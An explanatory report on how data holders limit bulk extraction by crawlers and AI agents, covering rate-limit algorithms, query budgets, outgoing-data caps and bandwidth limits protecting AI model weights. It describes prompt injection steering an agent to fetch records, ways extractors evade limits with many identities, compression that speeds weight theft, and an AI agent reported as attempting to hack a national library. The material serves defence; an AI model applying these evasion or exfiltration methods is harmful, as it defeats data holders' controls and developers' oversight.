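# Limiting bulk data extraction by AI systems: rate limits, intermediary servers and monitoring

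## What bulk extraction is, who does it and why data holders object

Bulk extraction means copying so much of a data collection, in one download or through many small requests, that the copy can replace the original. The collection may be a library's digitised books, a newspaper's archive, a company's customer records or a scientific database. The data holder is the organisation that runs the collection and decides who may read it. Search engines have copied websites for decades to index them. Since about 2022, companies that build AI models have collected data on a much larger scale to train those models, and AI systems have also begun to consult databases on their users' behalf. Most data holders want to keep answering individual questions, so they look for controls that allow single requests but prevent bulk extraction.

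One record might show what a film earned or where a manuscript is kept. The whole collection can be used to train a model, supply a rival service, or expose people whose details did little harm while they were scattered among millions of others. Someone who reads every record one at a time ends up with the same copy as someone who downloads the file, and no single request turns lookup into copying. The important measure is therefore coverage, the share of a collection's distinct records that an extractor has recovered. The coverage needed for a usable copy depends on its purpose. A rival directory needs nearly every record, while a model might learn a good deal from a tenth of them.

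A hypothetical database of 10 million records, each 2 kB, takes up 20 GB, which fits on a memory stick. If its 10,000 ordinary users each look at 50 records a day, they read 500,000 records, or 1 GB, daily. A program that copied the whole database in one day would add 10 million reads, raising the load on the servers to 21 times its usual level. A program that spread the copying over 200 days would get the same 20 GB but add only a tenth to the daily traffic, so an operator who monitored only the load would have little reason to notice.

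### Requests, keys and tool calls

A server is a computer, or a group of computers, that stores a collection and answers requests for parts of it. When a person clicks a link, the browser sends a request and the server returns a page. Programs can request pages in the same way, but many data holders also offer an application programming interface (API), which gives programs the data without the buttons and layout that people need.

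Each request carries a few clues about its origin. The internet address (IP address) identifies the connection it came through, though a whole school can share one address and one person can rent thousands. The user agent string is text that names the software making the request, but the name can be false. An account key is a secret code that the data holder issues to a customer, whose programs attach it to every request. A data holder can count a limit against an address, an account, a key or a verified person. Whichever it uses is called the client identity.

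A language model is a program trained on a very large body of examples to produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured instruction such as a database search. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next call, until the task is finished. The database receives each tool call as an ordinary request. Its log normally contains the search terms, but not the question the user typed or the reason for asking it.

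### Who extracts, and what appears in the log

The most familiar extractors are crawlers, programs that systematically visit pages or records and store them. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) describes how crawlers that gather training data download whatever they find on a site and follow every link to the next page. People who look at an online museum object spend six to eight seconds on it and then click one link or leave, whereas these crawlers request every version of every image and open all the links at once. They also run searches that people seldom make. The University of North Carolina's library received about 15 searches containing both "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, and 11,329 from thousands of addresses on a single day that December.

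Bulk extraction is hard to recognise from a single request, because each one is generally a request that a normal user might have made, according to Lyrasis, a membership organisation for library technology. Lyrasis says the signs of aggressive harvesting include up to millions of requests a day, sometimes from more than 200 addresses that belong to one harvester, with a user agent string that may change at each request. Some of the institutions that Weinberg interviewed reported hundreds of thousands of addresses, or even millions. The traffic can resemble a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server to disable it. But harvesters' operators need the server to keep running so that they can collect its data, and Lyrasis notes that harvesters often slow down or pause when a site falters.

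Unlike a bulk crawler, an agent that fetches something for a user requests a few pages on one subject when the user asks. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Voelker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data from those that fetch pages for an AI assistant and those that build the index of an AI search engine. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, illustrates how one company may run several of these under different names, such as one for its training crawler and another for its fetcher. The names help only if the operator is honest about what each crawler does. Even then, Liu and colleagues point out, a page fetched for an assistant could end up in training data if the company trains on its conversation logs.

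People disagree about whether such an agent should be treated like a person. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI company, of letting its agents scrape websites that prohibit crawling. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's query is an extension of that user, as ORF Middle East recounts. For bulk extraction, how much data an agent takes matters more than whether it counts as a person. An agent that looks up one film is doing what its user would have done by hand. An agent told to compare every film since 1950 may make tens of thousands of tool calls and retrieve most of the database, although nobody set out to copy it. Long runs of queries do occur. In May and June 2026 the website of Library and Archives Canada received 899 queries that The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) attributes to an AI agent.

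HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots (automated programs), found that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (Fortune, 2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from the same data that these agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, while training crawlers made up about two thirds. More than 95% of that AI-driven traffic involved shops, media, and travel and hospitality, so the proportions at a library or a scientific database may be quite different.

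An adversary can also extract data through someone else's agent. Suppose a university pays for access to the example database and gives its students an agent that holds the university's key. An outsider with a stolen student login can instruct the agent to fetch records page after page. An adversary can sometimes do the same by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. In both cases, the requests come from a familiar address and use a paying customer's valid key. Unless the university passes on which student asked, the data holder can only look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Students' questions tend to cluster around topics, while copying the database requires requesting every record. A patient adversary can disguise that pattern too, by shuffling the order and mixing in ordinary questions.

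### Server load

Data holders' best-documented complaint is that crawlers overload their servers. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a joint initiative of the University of Exeter and NYU Law, sent a short survey to mailing lists for people who work with the online collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania responded, and the lab followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email. Thirty-nine of the institutions had seen traffic increase. Of these, 27 attributed the increase wholly or partly to bots, and another seven thought bots might be the cause. Thirty-two of the 43 were taking active measures against bots.

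These figures don't show how common the problem is. Weinberg, who wrote up the survey, expects a strong response bias because institutions in trouble had more reason to answer. He also refers to AI training bots in his summary, although the survey question was only about "bot traffic" and several respondents inferred the bots' purpose from their behaviour. The interviews are more informative because they describe how the damage happens. One collection receives about 500 visits on a normal day and about 10,000 on one day a month. At another, the server's processor load jumped from under 25% to 100% within minutes and went straight back to 100% after a restart, until the bots left. A third recorded a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. Some respondents had bots but no trouble, since a server that normally runs at a fifth of its capacity can absorb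 twice the traffic.

Crawlers also cost sites more per page than human readers do. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in a cache, a fast store close to the reader, which can often handle human requests. Crawlers also request rarely read pages, which the main data centre has to deliver. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to The Signpost (2025). Among other measures, the foundation sells heavy users a separate API.

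*Re:Commons*, a University of Edinburgh white paper based on research with 115 people and organisations in cultural heritage, found that bots strain infrastructure to a degree that sometimes resembles a cyberattack, according to the Museums Association's *Sector warned of 'acute threat' posed by AI scraping bots* (2026). In November, *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) described academic library sites that slowed or crashed. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the owner of a donor database with 1.5 million pages counted 3.6 million bot requests in one day and, during one week in August, 214 bot page loads for each human one. PPC Land reported in 2026 that bots accounted for 57.4% of requests for web pages across the sites Cloudflare serves in the week to 5 June.

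The share of crawling that serves training is harder to establish. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put it at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* reports that Cloudflare has since reclassified its training and search figures, so part of the rise could come from that change.

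### Payment, privacy and dangerous uses

A crawler can take what a data holder sells even if it reads slowly enough to spare the server. Publishers tolerated search engines because they sent readers. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor who came back through its products, and PatronView's owner measured 35,000 to one on his own site a year later. He also blocked an Amazon crawler that had never sent him a visitor and was reading 117,000 pages a day, fast enough to cover his whole site in under two weeks. It is harder to show that readers then stop coming. Human visits to Wikipedia fell by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, but Wikimedia blames search engines and social media as well as language models.

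Licences are the usual remedy, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. A licence notice alone does not seem to deter bots, since Weinberg found no sign that they treated openly licensed and restricted collections differently. A data holder who wants payment therefore has to know who is reading and be able to refuse those who have not paid, however slowly they read, while a customer who has paid may take all 10 million records.

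Data holders often object to bulk extraction both because it strains their servers and because they sell the data. The-Numbers.com, a database of film revenues, licenses its data commercially and also shows data free of charge. According to Hackaday's *How Film Industry Data Website The-Numbers.com Got Mauled By Bots* (2026), the site went more or less offline for a few months after waves of scrapers around 2024 and December 2025. Bots connected with prediction markets, where people bet on events, were one of the largest sources of the traffic, and blocking only crawlers that collect AI training data would not have stopped them.

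Privacy raises a different difficulty, because the records may be harmless individually or already public. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of a million faces from openly licensed photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for research on facial recognition. Weinberg recalls that many of the people who had uploaded the pictures were surprised, because they had shared them with human viewers in mind. With medical or financial records, a single disclosure can do harm, so a limit on volume comes too late to prevent it. The data holder has to decide which fields each reader may see, and work out whether someone could combine permitted answers to infer a forbidden one.

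A few collections could be dangerous as a whole. Suppose the 10 million records are laboratory measurements of how mutations change the behaviour of viruses. Looking up one mutation is useful to a biologist, but a model trained on all of them might help someone design a more harmful virus. Delaying extraction helps much less here than it does for a museum with a busy server, because anyone who gets one complete copy can duplicate it without returning to the database. The data holder therefore has to prevent the first copy, and may have to keep the data where nobody can download it.

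Stricter controls also affect readers the data holder wants to serve. Heritage institutions told the Edinburgh researchers that they were willing to share data with AI companies, but had resorted to blocking because the traffic was unsustainable and they had no dialogue with those companies. Open-access repositories sometimes shut out scholarly aggregators and indexing services when they defended themselves against bots, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, points out that librarians, researchers and journalists also need crawlers. A museum that only wants to keep its server running has no reason to subject these users to restrictions suited to a collection of virus data.

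### The controls

Data holders can combine several measures, which differ in what they count and in how close they let the reader come to the data:

- A rate limit is a ceiling on the requests, records or bytes that one client identity may have in a period of time.
- A query budget is a ceiling on the total that a client may ask for or receive, and it does not refill as time passes.
- An outgoing-data cap limits everything that leaves the system, whoever asks for it.
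- Identification of clients, through declared names, keys, signatures or tests, gives the other limits something reliable to count against.
- An intermediary server receives the request of the end user or agent, queries the data itself and passes on only a permitted answer.
- A secure research platform lets approved users analyse data that they may not download, and people or software inspect every file before it leaves, a step known as the output check.
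- Monitoring means searching the logs for signs of extraction early enough to stop it before the copy is complete.

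## Rate limits: what they count and how long they delay a full copy

Operators mostly set rate limits to stop one client from slowing the service for everyone else, and a limit that achieves this may do little against copying. How long a limit delays a full copy depends on what the operator counts, the period it covers, and how many client identities the extractor can use.

### How a server counts requests

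Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes how Cloudflare enforces a limit that a site owner sets, such as 50 requests a minute for a certain page. Cloudflare's servers count the matching requests from each internet address. Once the count exceeds the limit, they send the client an error page and stop forwarding its requests to the site.

The simplest way to count requests is the fixed window. For each client, the server stores a counter and the time the current window ends. Each request adds one to the counter, the server refuses requests beyond the limit, and the counter returns to zero when the window ends. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the Python software library `limits`, has an example with a limit of 10 requests a minute. If a client's first request arrives at 00:00:45, its window runs until 00:01:45, and the server rejects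 an eleventh request before then.

A client can use the reset to send twice the limit in a short burst. If the limit is 100 requests a minute and the windows follow the clock, the client can send 100 requests in the last second before 12:01 and another 100 in the first second after it. The server then handles 200 requests in two seconds, although neither window contains more than 100. Arcjet warns of this doubling in *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*. Starting each window at the client's first request hardly helps, because the client can send one request to open the window, 99 just before it closes and 100 straight afterwards.

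A moving window removes this loophole. The server stores the time of every request, and with a limit of 10 a minute it allows a new one only if the tenth most recent was at least 60 seconds ago. This takes more memory, since a limit of 5,000 requests an hour means storing up to 5,000 timestamps for each client.

Cloudflare chose a cheaper approximation, the sliding window, which needs only two counters per client, one for the current window and one for the previous window:

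estimated count = current count + previous count × (window length − time elapsed) / window length

In Desgats' example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still fall within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. The formula assumes that the 42 requests were evenly spread. If they all came in the last second of the previous minute, the client has made 60 requests in the last 60 seconds and is over the limit. Such errors seem to be rare in practice. Desgats found that the method wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources.

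*Rate Limiting*, by Bayes Esports, compares the token bucket to a wallet that holds at most 50 gold coins. Each request uses one coin, and the wallet gains one coin a second until it is full. The server stores the number of coins and the time it last updated them. When a request arrives, the server adds the coins gained since then, up to a total of 50, and then either takes one away or, if there are none, refuses the request. A client with a full wallet can therefore send 50 requests at once, but over a longer period it can send at most those 50 plus one for each second. The leaky bucket, which Desgats also describes, reverses the calculation, using a counter that rises with each request and falls at the permitted rate.

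These differences matter if a sudden burst might overload the server, but they have little effect on slow copying. If a limit of 1,000 records a day resets at midnight, a client can take 2,000 records in a few minutes around midnight. Over any ten-day period, though, it can take at most 11,000, because the period overlaps at most 11 daily windows.

### What the refused client receives

Every response from a web server carries a three-digit status code. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines 429, "Too Many Requests", for a client that has exceeded a rate limit. The response may include a Retry-After field, which gives the number of seconds to wait. Under the standard, the operator decides how to identify a client and what to count. A server under attack can drop connections instead of replying, because sending millions of refusals also uses its resources.

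Operators handle excess requests differently. In *Rate Limits and Throttling*, EBSCO tells libraries that use its research databases to retry a refused request after a brief pause. OpenAI's *Rate limits* page warns that refused requests also count towards the limit, so a program that keeps retrying stays blocked. The forecasting company Oxford Economics delays excess requests instead of refusing them, according to its guide *API Databank*.

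A refusal only delays an extractor, because the record will still be there later. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a standard way for servers to tell clients how much of their allowance is left. This would help a well-behaved program slow down before it gets an error, but a harvester could use the same numbers to run just below the limit.

### Choosing what to count

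Requests are the easiest to count, but one request may return a single record or thousands. *API Rate Limits* says that Trading Economics allows five requests a second, each returning up to 10,000 rows of historical data. At that pace a client could collect 10 million rows in 200 seconds. On a site that shows one record per page, collecting 10 million records at five requests a second would take about 23 days.

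Counting records closes this gap, since 1,000 records use up the same allowance whether they arrive together or one at a time. The operator also has to count records listed in search results, because a list that displays the main fields reveals much of each record's content.

Limits counted in bytes suit collections of files that vary greatly in size, such as scanned books. However, bytes are a poor measure of value, since 500 MB might hold one film and would hold 250,000 records from the example database.

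Some operators count the work that a request causes. In 2016, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) calculated a request's weight by multiplying the numbers of sites, attributes, years and time intervals, and accepted weights up to 175 million. A request for one year of hourly values of a single attribute could therefore cover almost 20,000 sites. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes statistics on its member countries, announced in *API query parameter restrictions* (2026) that it would reject certain sorting queries from programs on datasets with more than 20 million observations. Such rules protect the server from heavy processing, but a client can still copy the data with simpler queries.

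AI providers count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, because longer requests cost more to serve. A token averages about four characters of English, so a 2 kB record is roughly 500 tokens. Providers and website operators often don't count material that costs them little to serve. Anthropic doesn't count most tokens that its servers have stored from an earlier request, and Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, generally doesn't count pages served from a cache. This makes sense for managing load, but cached pages are as valuable as any others to someone copying the site.

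Counting distinct records comes closest to measuring how much of the database a client has copied. Someone who consults the same 50 records every day for a year makes 18,250 lookups but holds only 50 records, while an extractor seldom has a reason to fetch a record twice. To count distinct records, the server must store which ones each client has seen. At one bit for each of the 10 million records, this takes 1.25 MB per client, or 12.5 GB for all 10,000 users. It takes much less if the server stores short lists for users who read few records.

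### A program that reads day and night

A per-minute limit only restrains users who send requests quickly. Oxford Economics' *API* guide sets a limit of about 60 requests a minute with no daily maximum, and allows customers to page through the entire databank. A person would rarely reach 60 requests a minute. An agent that sends one request a second around the clock never exceeds the limit, yet it makes 86,400 requests a day, over 1,700 times as many as an ordinary user of the example database. Even at one record per request, it would copy all 10 million records in that database in 116 days.

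The Amazon crawler read 117,000 pages a day from PatronView's donor database, an average of 1.4 pages a second. That rate is well within the limit at Read the Docs, which asks automated visitors to stay under four a second.

Operators can add a second limit over a longer period. Polli and colleagues give an example that combines 100 requests a minute with 1,000 a day. The minute limit alone would permit 144,000 requests a day, so the daily limit cuts what a program that runs continuously can request by more than 99%, without blocking someone who makes 80 requests in a busy minute. Statistics Poland's Local Data Bank applies separate quotas for a second, 15 minutes, 12 hours and 7 days at the same time, according to the *Rate Limiting* guide for pyBDL, a program that reads the bank.

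It helps to make the longest window very long, because people's reading is uneven and a daily limit has to leave room for their busiest days. If ordinary users average 50 records a day, a daily limit of 1,000 is 20 times what they normally need, and an agent that reaches it every day collects 365,000 records in a year. A yearly quota only has to cover the year's total, which is 18,250 records for a user who reads 50 new ones every day. The data holder could therefore keep the daily limit and add a quota of 20,000 distinct records a year. Users could still reach the daily limit on up to 20 days a year, but one client would need 500 years to copy the database instead of 27.

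An extractor with many accounts can get around the yearly quota too. Under the daily limit alone, 28 identities can copy everything within a year, and the yearly quota raises that number to 500. But 500 identities can finish in 20 days, because each can use its whole yearly quota at the start. A query budget never refills, so it would also stop a client from getting more queries by waiting for the next year. The draft by Polli and colleagues allows such a budget, and one of its examples has 999 requests available and no time window.

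### The time to a full copy

Suppose an extractor has *k* client identities, each of which may make *q* requests a day, and each request returns *b* records. The extractor receives *k* × *q* × *b* records a day. After *T* days it has *T* × *k* × *q* × *b* records, and it has finished when this equals *N*, the number of records in the collection. Therefore:

*T* = *N* / (*k* × *q* × *b*)

This is a minimum because it assumes that the extractor uses every allowance in full and never receives the same record twice. Avoiding repeats is realistic if the extractor can page through the collection or request records by number.

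If the example database limits each client to 1,000 records a day, then *q* × *b* is 1,000. Copying the whole database with one identity takes 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With 1,000 identities, it takes 10 days. An extractor that needs only a tenth of the records, perhaps to train a model, takes 1,000 days with one identity and one day with 1,000.

A change in any of the three quantities in the denominator can be offset by changing another. If the data holder halves the limit, the extractor can double the number of identities. Cutting the limit from 1,000 records a day to 50 would lengthen a full copy by 1,000 identities from 10 days to 200. But the average user reads 50 records a day, so the cut would interrupt ordinary users whenever they read more than usual. Lowering the limit is worthwhile as long as getting another identity burdens the extractor more than the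 tighter limit burdens legitimate users.

Internet addresses are often cheap, so a bot operator can spread requests across many of them. Duke University Libraries' catalogue of books and media normally receives about one request a second, but it was receiving more than 40 a second when bots brought it down. Duke says such bots use thousands of addresses. If 4,000 addresses split 40 requests a second evenly, each sends one every 100 seconds. Duke asks crawlers to wait at least 10 seconds between requests, so every one of those addresses would comply.

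*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists queries from many false identities among the threats that users pose to AI services. Operators can respond by tying limits to something that takes money or effort to acquire. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, set weekly limits on certificates for each registered domain name, because people have to pay for domains.

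### Limits in force

The OECD introduced rate limits for programs in November 2024. In June 2026 it listed them as 20 queries a minute and 20 data downloads an hour, with a temporary block for anyone who exceeded them. In its answers to common questions, the OECD (2024) instead gives a limit of 60 downloads an hour through both the browser and the API. Those answers were online in September 2026, so 60 is probably the more recent number. The OECD adds that it is working towards relaxing the limits once it has better infrastructure.

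It clearly isn't trying to prevent copying. It advises users to send large, consolidated queries, store the results locally, and split datasets of more than 10 million records into slices. A client that received the example database in ten slices could have all of it well within the hourly limit.

Duke University Libraries temporarily block an account that downloads more than 500 MB of licensed resources within 30 minutes. A researcher could save 250 articles of 2 MB each in that time without being blocked, so few readers are likely to notice the limit. A program that stayed just below it could download about 20 GB in 20 hours. Duke therefore also forbids systematic or bulk downloading at any speed, but it can't enforce that rule by counting recent bytes.

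The table shows how long one client, reading without a break, would take to copy the example database of 10 million records under several published limits. The operators that set these limits have collections of different sizes, and many of their users have permission to copy, so the times only illustrate the formula.

| Limit | One record per request | 1,000 records per request |
|---|---|---|
| Example database: 1,000 records a day | 27 years | 27 years |
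| OECD: 20 downloads an hour | 57 years | 21 days |
| OECD: 60 downloads an hour | 19 years | 7 days |
| Oxford Economics: 60 requests a minute | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| Read the Docs: 4 requests a second | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| EBSCO: 10 requests a second | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| Duke University Libraries: 500 MB in 30 minutes | 20 hours | 20 hours |

AI providers limit access to their models in several ways at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute, and caps spending at $500 a month. A customer who sent 4,000 requests a minute for a whole month would make about 173 million requests, and would reach the spending cap before the month ended unless each request cost less than 0.0003 cents. The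 monthly cap therefore restricts a steady user more than the per-minute limits do.

OpenAI has limits per minute and per day, and whichever a customer reaches first applies. Google counts daily requests in a fixed window that resets at midnight Pacific time, but measures spending over a rolling 10 minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly a customer's use may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

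Customers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can't gain capacity by creating more keys, because Anthropic counts per organisation, Google per project, and OpenAI per organisation and project. This keeps *k* small, but it also puts everyone in an organisation behind one identity. For example, a university's 2,000 students might together read 100,000 records a day from the example database through the university's key. If the data holder allows that key 200,000 a day, someone with a stolen student login can use the spare half to copy the whole database in 100 days. The university therefore has to set a limit for each student as well. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual users, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed them.

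These limits protect the AI providers' services but do little to protect the databases that agents consult. At 500 tokens a record, an agent could pass the entire example database through Claude Opus 5.5 in about 42 hours without exceeding the per-minute input limit, although the spending cap might stop it sooner. The agent could also write a short program that downloads the records to disk. The model would then never read them, so the token limits would hardly apply.

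### Heavy legitimate users

Some researchers need far more records than an ordinary reader. At 1,000 records a day, someone screening 8,000 abstracts for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, needs eight days. A text-mining project that needs 2 million records would take five and a half years. An archive that wants to preserve everything would take 27 years, as long as an extractor with one account, so the number of records a client has read can't be used to determine its purpose.

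Rate limits counted over short windows can also cause problems. Shen (2026), in *openalex-cli metadata download "Rate limited" error*, describes downloading records from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, with 200 parallel processes. The download averaged 60 to 70 works a second, which Shen thought was too slow to exceed a limit of 100 requests a second, but rate limit errors still appeared occasionally. Several processes may have sent requests at the same moment, although Shen's test didn't settle the cause.

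Bots can also use up the allowance of legitimate users. EBSCO finds that few customers exceed its limit of 10 requests a second, and that those who do have usually let crawlers use a public search page that forwards every query to EBSCO. EBSCO then refuses requests from the library's readers as well as from the bots.

Data holders usually respond by giving heavy users another way to get the data. A holder can publish the whole collection as a monthly file, so that an archive makes one download instead of 10 million requests. The holder can also publish smaller files containing only the changes. The OECD lets programs request only the observations that have changed since a given date. AI providers have a similar arrangement for large jobs that can wait. Anthropic accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests under separate limits, and requests sent through OpenAI's batch service don't count against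 a customer's normal limits.

A bulk file solves the problem if the data holder is concerned only about server load. A data holder who sells the data, or fears what people could do with a complete copy, won't want to release one but can grant higher limits to particular users. EBSCO, Anthropic and Read the Docs all invite customers or visitors to ask for higher limits, and Duke tells researchers to discuss their projects with a subject specialist.

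Individual permission takes staff time, and newcomers without institutional backing may find it harder to get. It also creates accounts worth stealing. In the formula, one researcher with a limit of 100,000 records a day counts as 100 ordinary identities and could copy the example database in 100 days. The data holder can reduce that risk by limiting the permission to the part of the collection the project needs and setting an end date.

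Sometimes the data holder can't give permission. Duke's catalogues include copyrighted records that the library licenses from others under contracts that forbid it to distribute them, so a researcher who wants a full copy would have to ask the records' owners.

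## Caps on all outgoing data: when a limit binds whoever is asking

An extractor with enough identities can get around any limit on individual clients, but not a cap on outgoing data that all clients share. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study of how far software can compress text written by language models, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) state that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB from it, whatever method they use.

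A cap on all outgoing data holds against a thousand fake accounts, a stolen key, or an intruder who controls the server itself. But data sent to legitimate users also counts towards the cap, so the data holder has to set it above what those users need. An extractor can take whatever they leave unused.

### Spare capacity

The time needed for a full copy depends on that unused part:

time to a full copy = size after compression / (cap − legitimate traffic)

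Users of the example database read an average of 500,000 records a day, or 1 GB. If the data holder caps outgoing data at 2 GB a day, reading can double before the server refuses requests, but an extractor can use the spare 1 GB a day to copy all 20 GB in 20 days. To make the copy take a year, the data holder would have to set the cap only 55 MB a day, or 5.5%, above average use, and a moderately busy day would exhaust it.

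A trained AI model might be stored in a 1 TB file. If the cap on the system that holds it leaves 10 GB a day to spare, copying out the whole file takes 100 days without compression. How well a cap works depends on the size of the protected data relative to a day's ordinary traffic. The example database is only 20 times as large as a day's traffic.

The extractor may need less time, because traffic varies and the cap has to accommodate the busiest day. If the database's busiest day brings three times the average traffic, the cap must be at least 3 GB, which leaves 2 GB unused on a typical day and shortens the copying time to 10 days.

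An extractor that doesn't mind being noticed can also flood the server with requests. If the server answers requests in the order they arrive until it reaches the cap, the flood will take nearly the whole allowance, and most users will get errors. A full copy would then take a little over 10 days under the 2 GB cap. The data holder would notice the outage, but a count of total traffic doesn't show which requests to refuse, so limits on individual clients are still useful underneath the cap.

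### Protecting the weights of AI models

The best-developed use of outgoing-data caps is to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights rarely need to move, and they are usually far larger than the text the model produces for its users.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer might build such a cap. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, whose operations the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

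Under the draft, the developer keeps the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of an internal network that has no connection to outside networks. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. An intruder who took over the computers inside could switch off a software limit but could not make a slow physical link carry more data. For example, a 1 megabit per second link carries at most 10.8 GB a day. The cap is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt.

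In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues say that a cap on outgoing data works only if the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls. They also suggest reducing legitimate traffic, so that the cap can be lower, by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combining results before sending them out, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

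Anything too large for the link has to leave on encrypted physical media. This could seriously hinder a developer that trains one model across several data centres, because the computers normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may prove infeasible under the rule. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. They don't specify the bandwidth limits, so it isn't yet possible to calculate how many days the standard would gain.

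Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4, including "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic called this control experimental, whereas many of its other new measures followed established practice. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It reported that setting the limits also helped by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

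In February 2026 Anthropic described the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed that the controls make copying them slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevent it. The protections were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic's announcement of the controls gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't apply the formula to them.

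A stricter approach is to disconnect the systems altogether. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Even an isolated model has to send its answers somewhere, so developers must still decide how much data may cross the boundary.

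### Compression on both sides

An intruder inside the system can compress the data before sending it out, so extracting a full copy takes less time. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that model weights can be compressed much further than developers normally compress them. Unlike a developer, a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run efficiently and can accept one that needs further training before it works well, as long as that training costs far less than training a new model.

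Brown and colleagues claim that compression can shrink the data 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the transfer from months to days. At 16 times, the 1 TB file shrinks to 62.5 GB and takes about six days to send at 10 GB of spare capacity a day. At 100 times, it takes one day.

Each additional day an intruder needs gives the defender another chance to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a copy that takes *T* days undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2%, an intruder who needs 100 days has about a 13% chance of finishing undetected, compared with about 89% for one who needs six days.

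The evidence for the higher compression figures is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter, and it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models usually use 16 bits per parameter, so this is compression by a factor of about 14, slightly less than the 16 they state. They also tested a model with 7 billion parameters, and they project that a factor of 160 may be possible for one with 70 billion, because the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals. They did not test how well a model restored from such a small file would perform.

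Copying time also depends on how much the file has already been compressed. Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly run models already compressed by a factor of two or four. If the 1 TB file has already shrunk by a factor of four, a total factor of 16 leaves only another factor of four to gain, and copying it would take 25 days instead of six. Brown and colleagues also examined ways to make weights harder to compress, which would lengthen the copying time, but they thought hidden marks that identify a stolen copy were a more attractive defence because they are effective and need few resources. Such marks help after a theft but don't slow it down.

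The data holder can use compression as well. If legitimate output takes up less space, the cap can be lower without interrupting anyone. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model adapted to the topic of the conversation to compress chat text to about 9% of its original size without losing anything. They measured the original as tokens, which take up less space than ordinary text. By the same measure, gzip, a widely used compression program, only reached 77%. When they also asked a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the result was around 3% of the original.

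Suppose users receive 10 GB of model output a day and the developer always sets the cap at twice the legitimate traffic. The table applies the formula to the 1 TB file.

| Legitimate output | Weights not compressed | Weights compressed 16 times | Weights compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compressed, 10 GB a day | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Compressed to 9% | 3 years | 69 days | 11 days |
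| Rewritten and compressed to 3% | 9 years | 208 days | 33 days |

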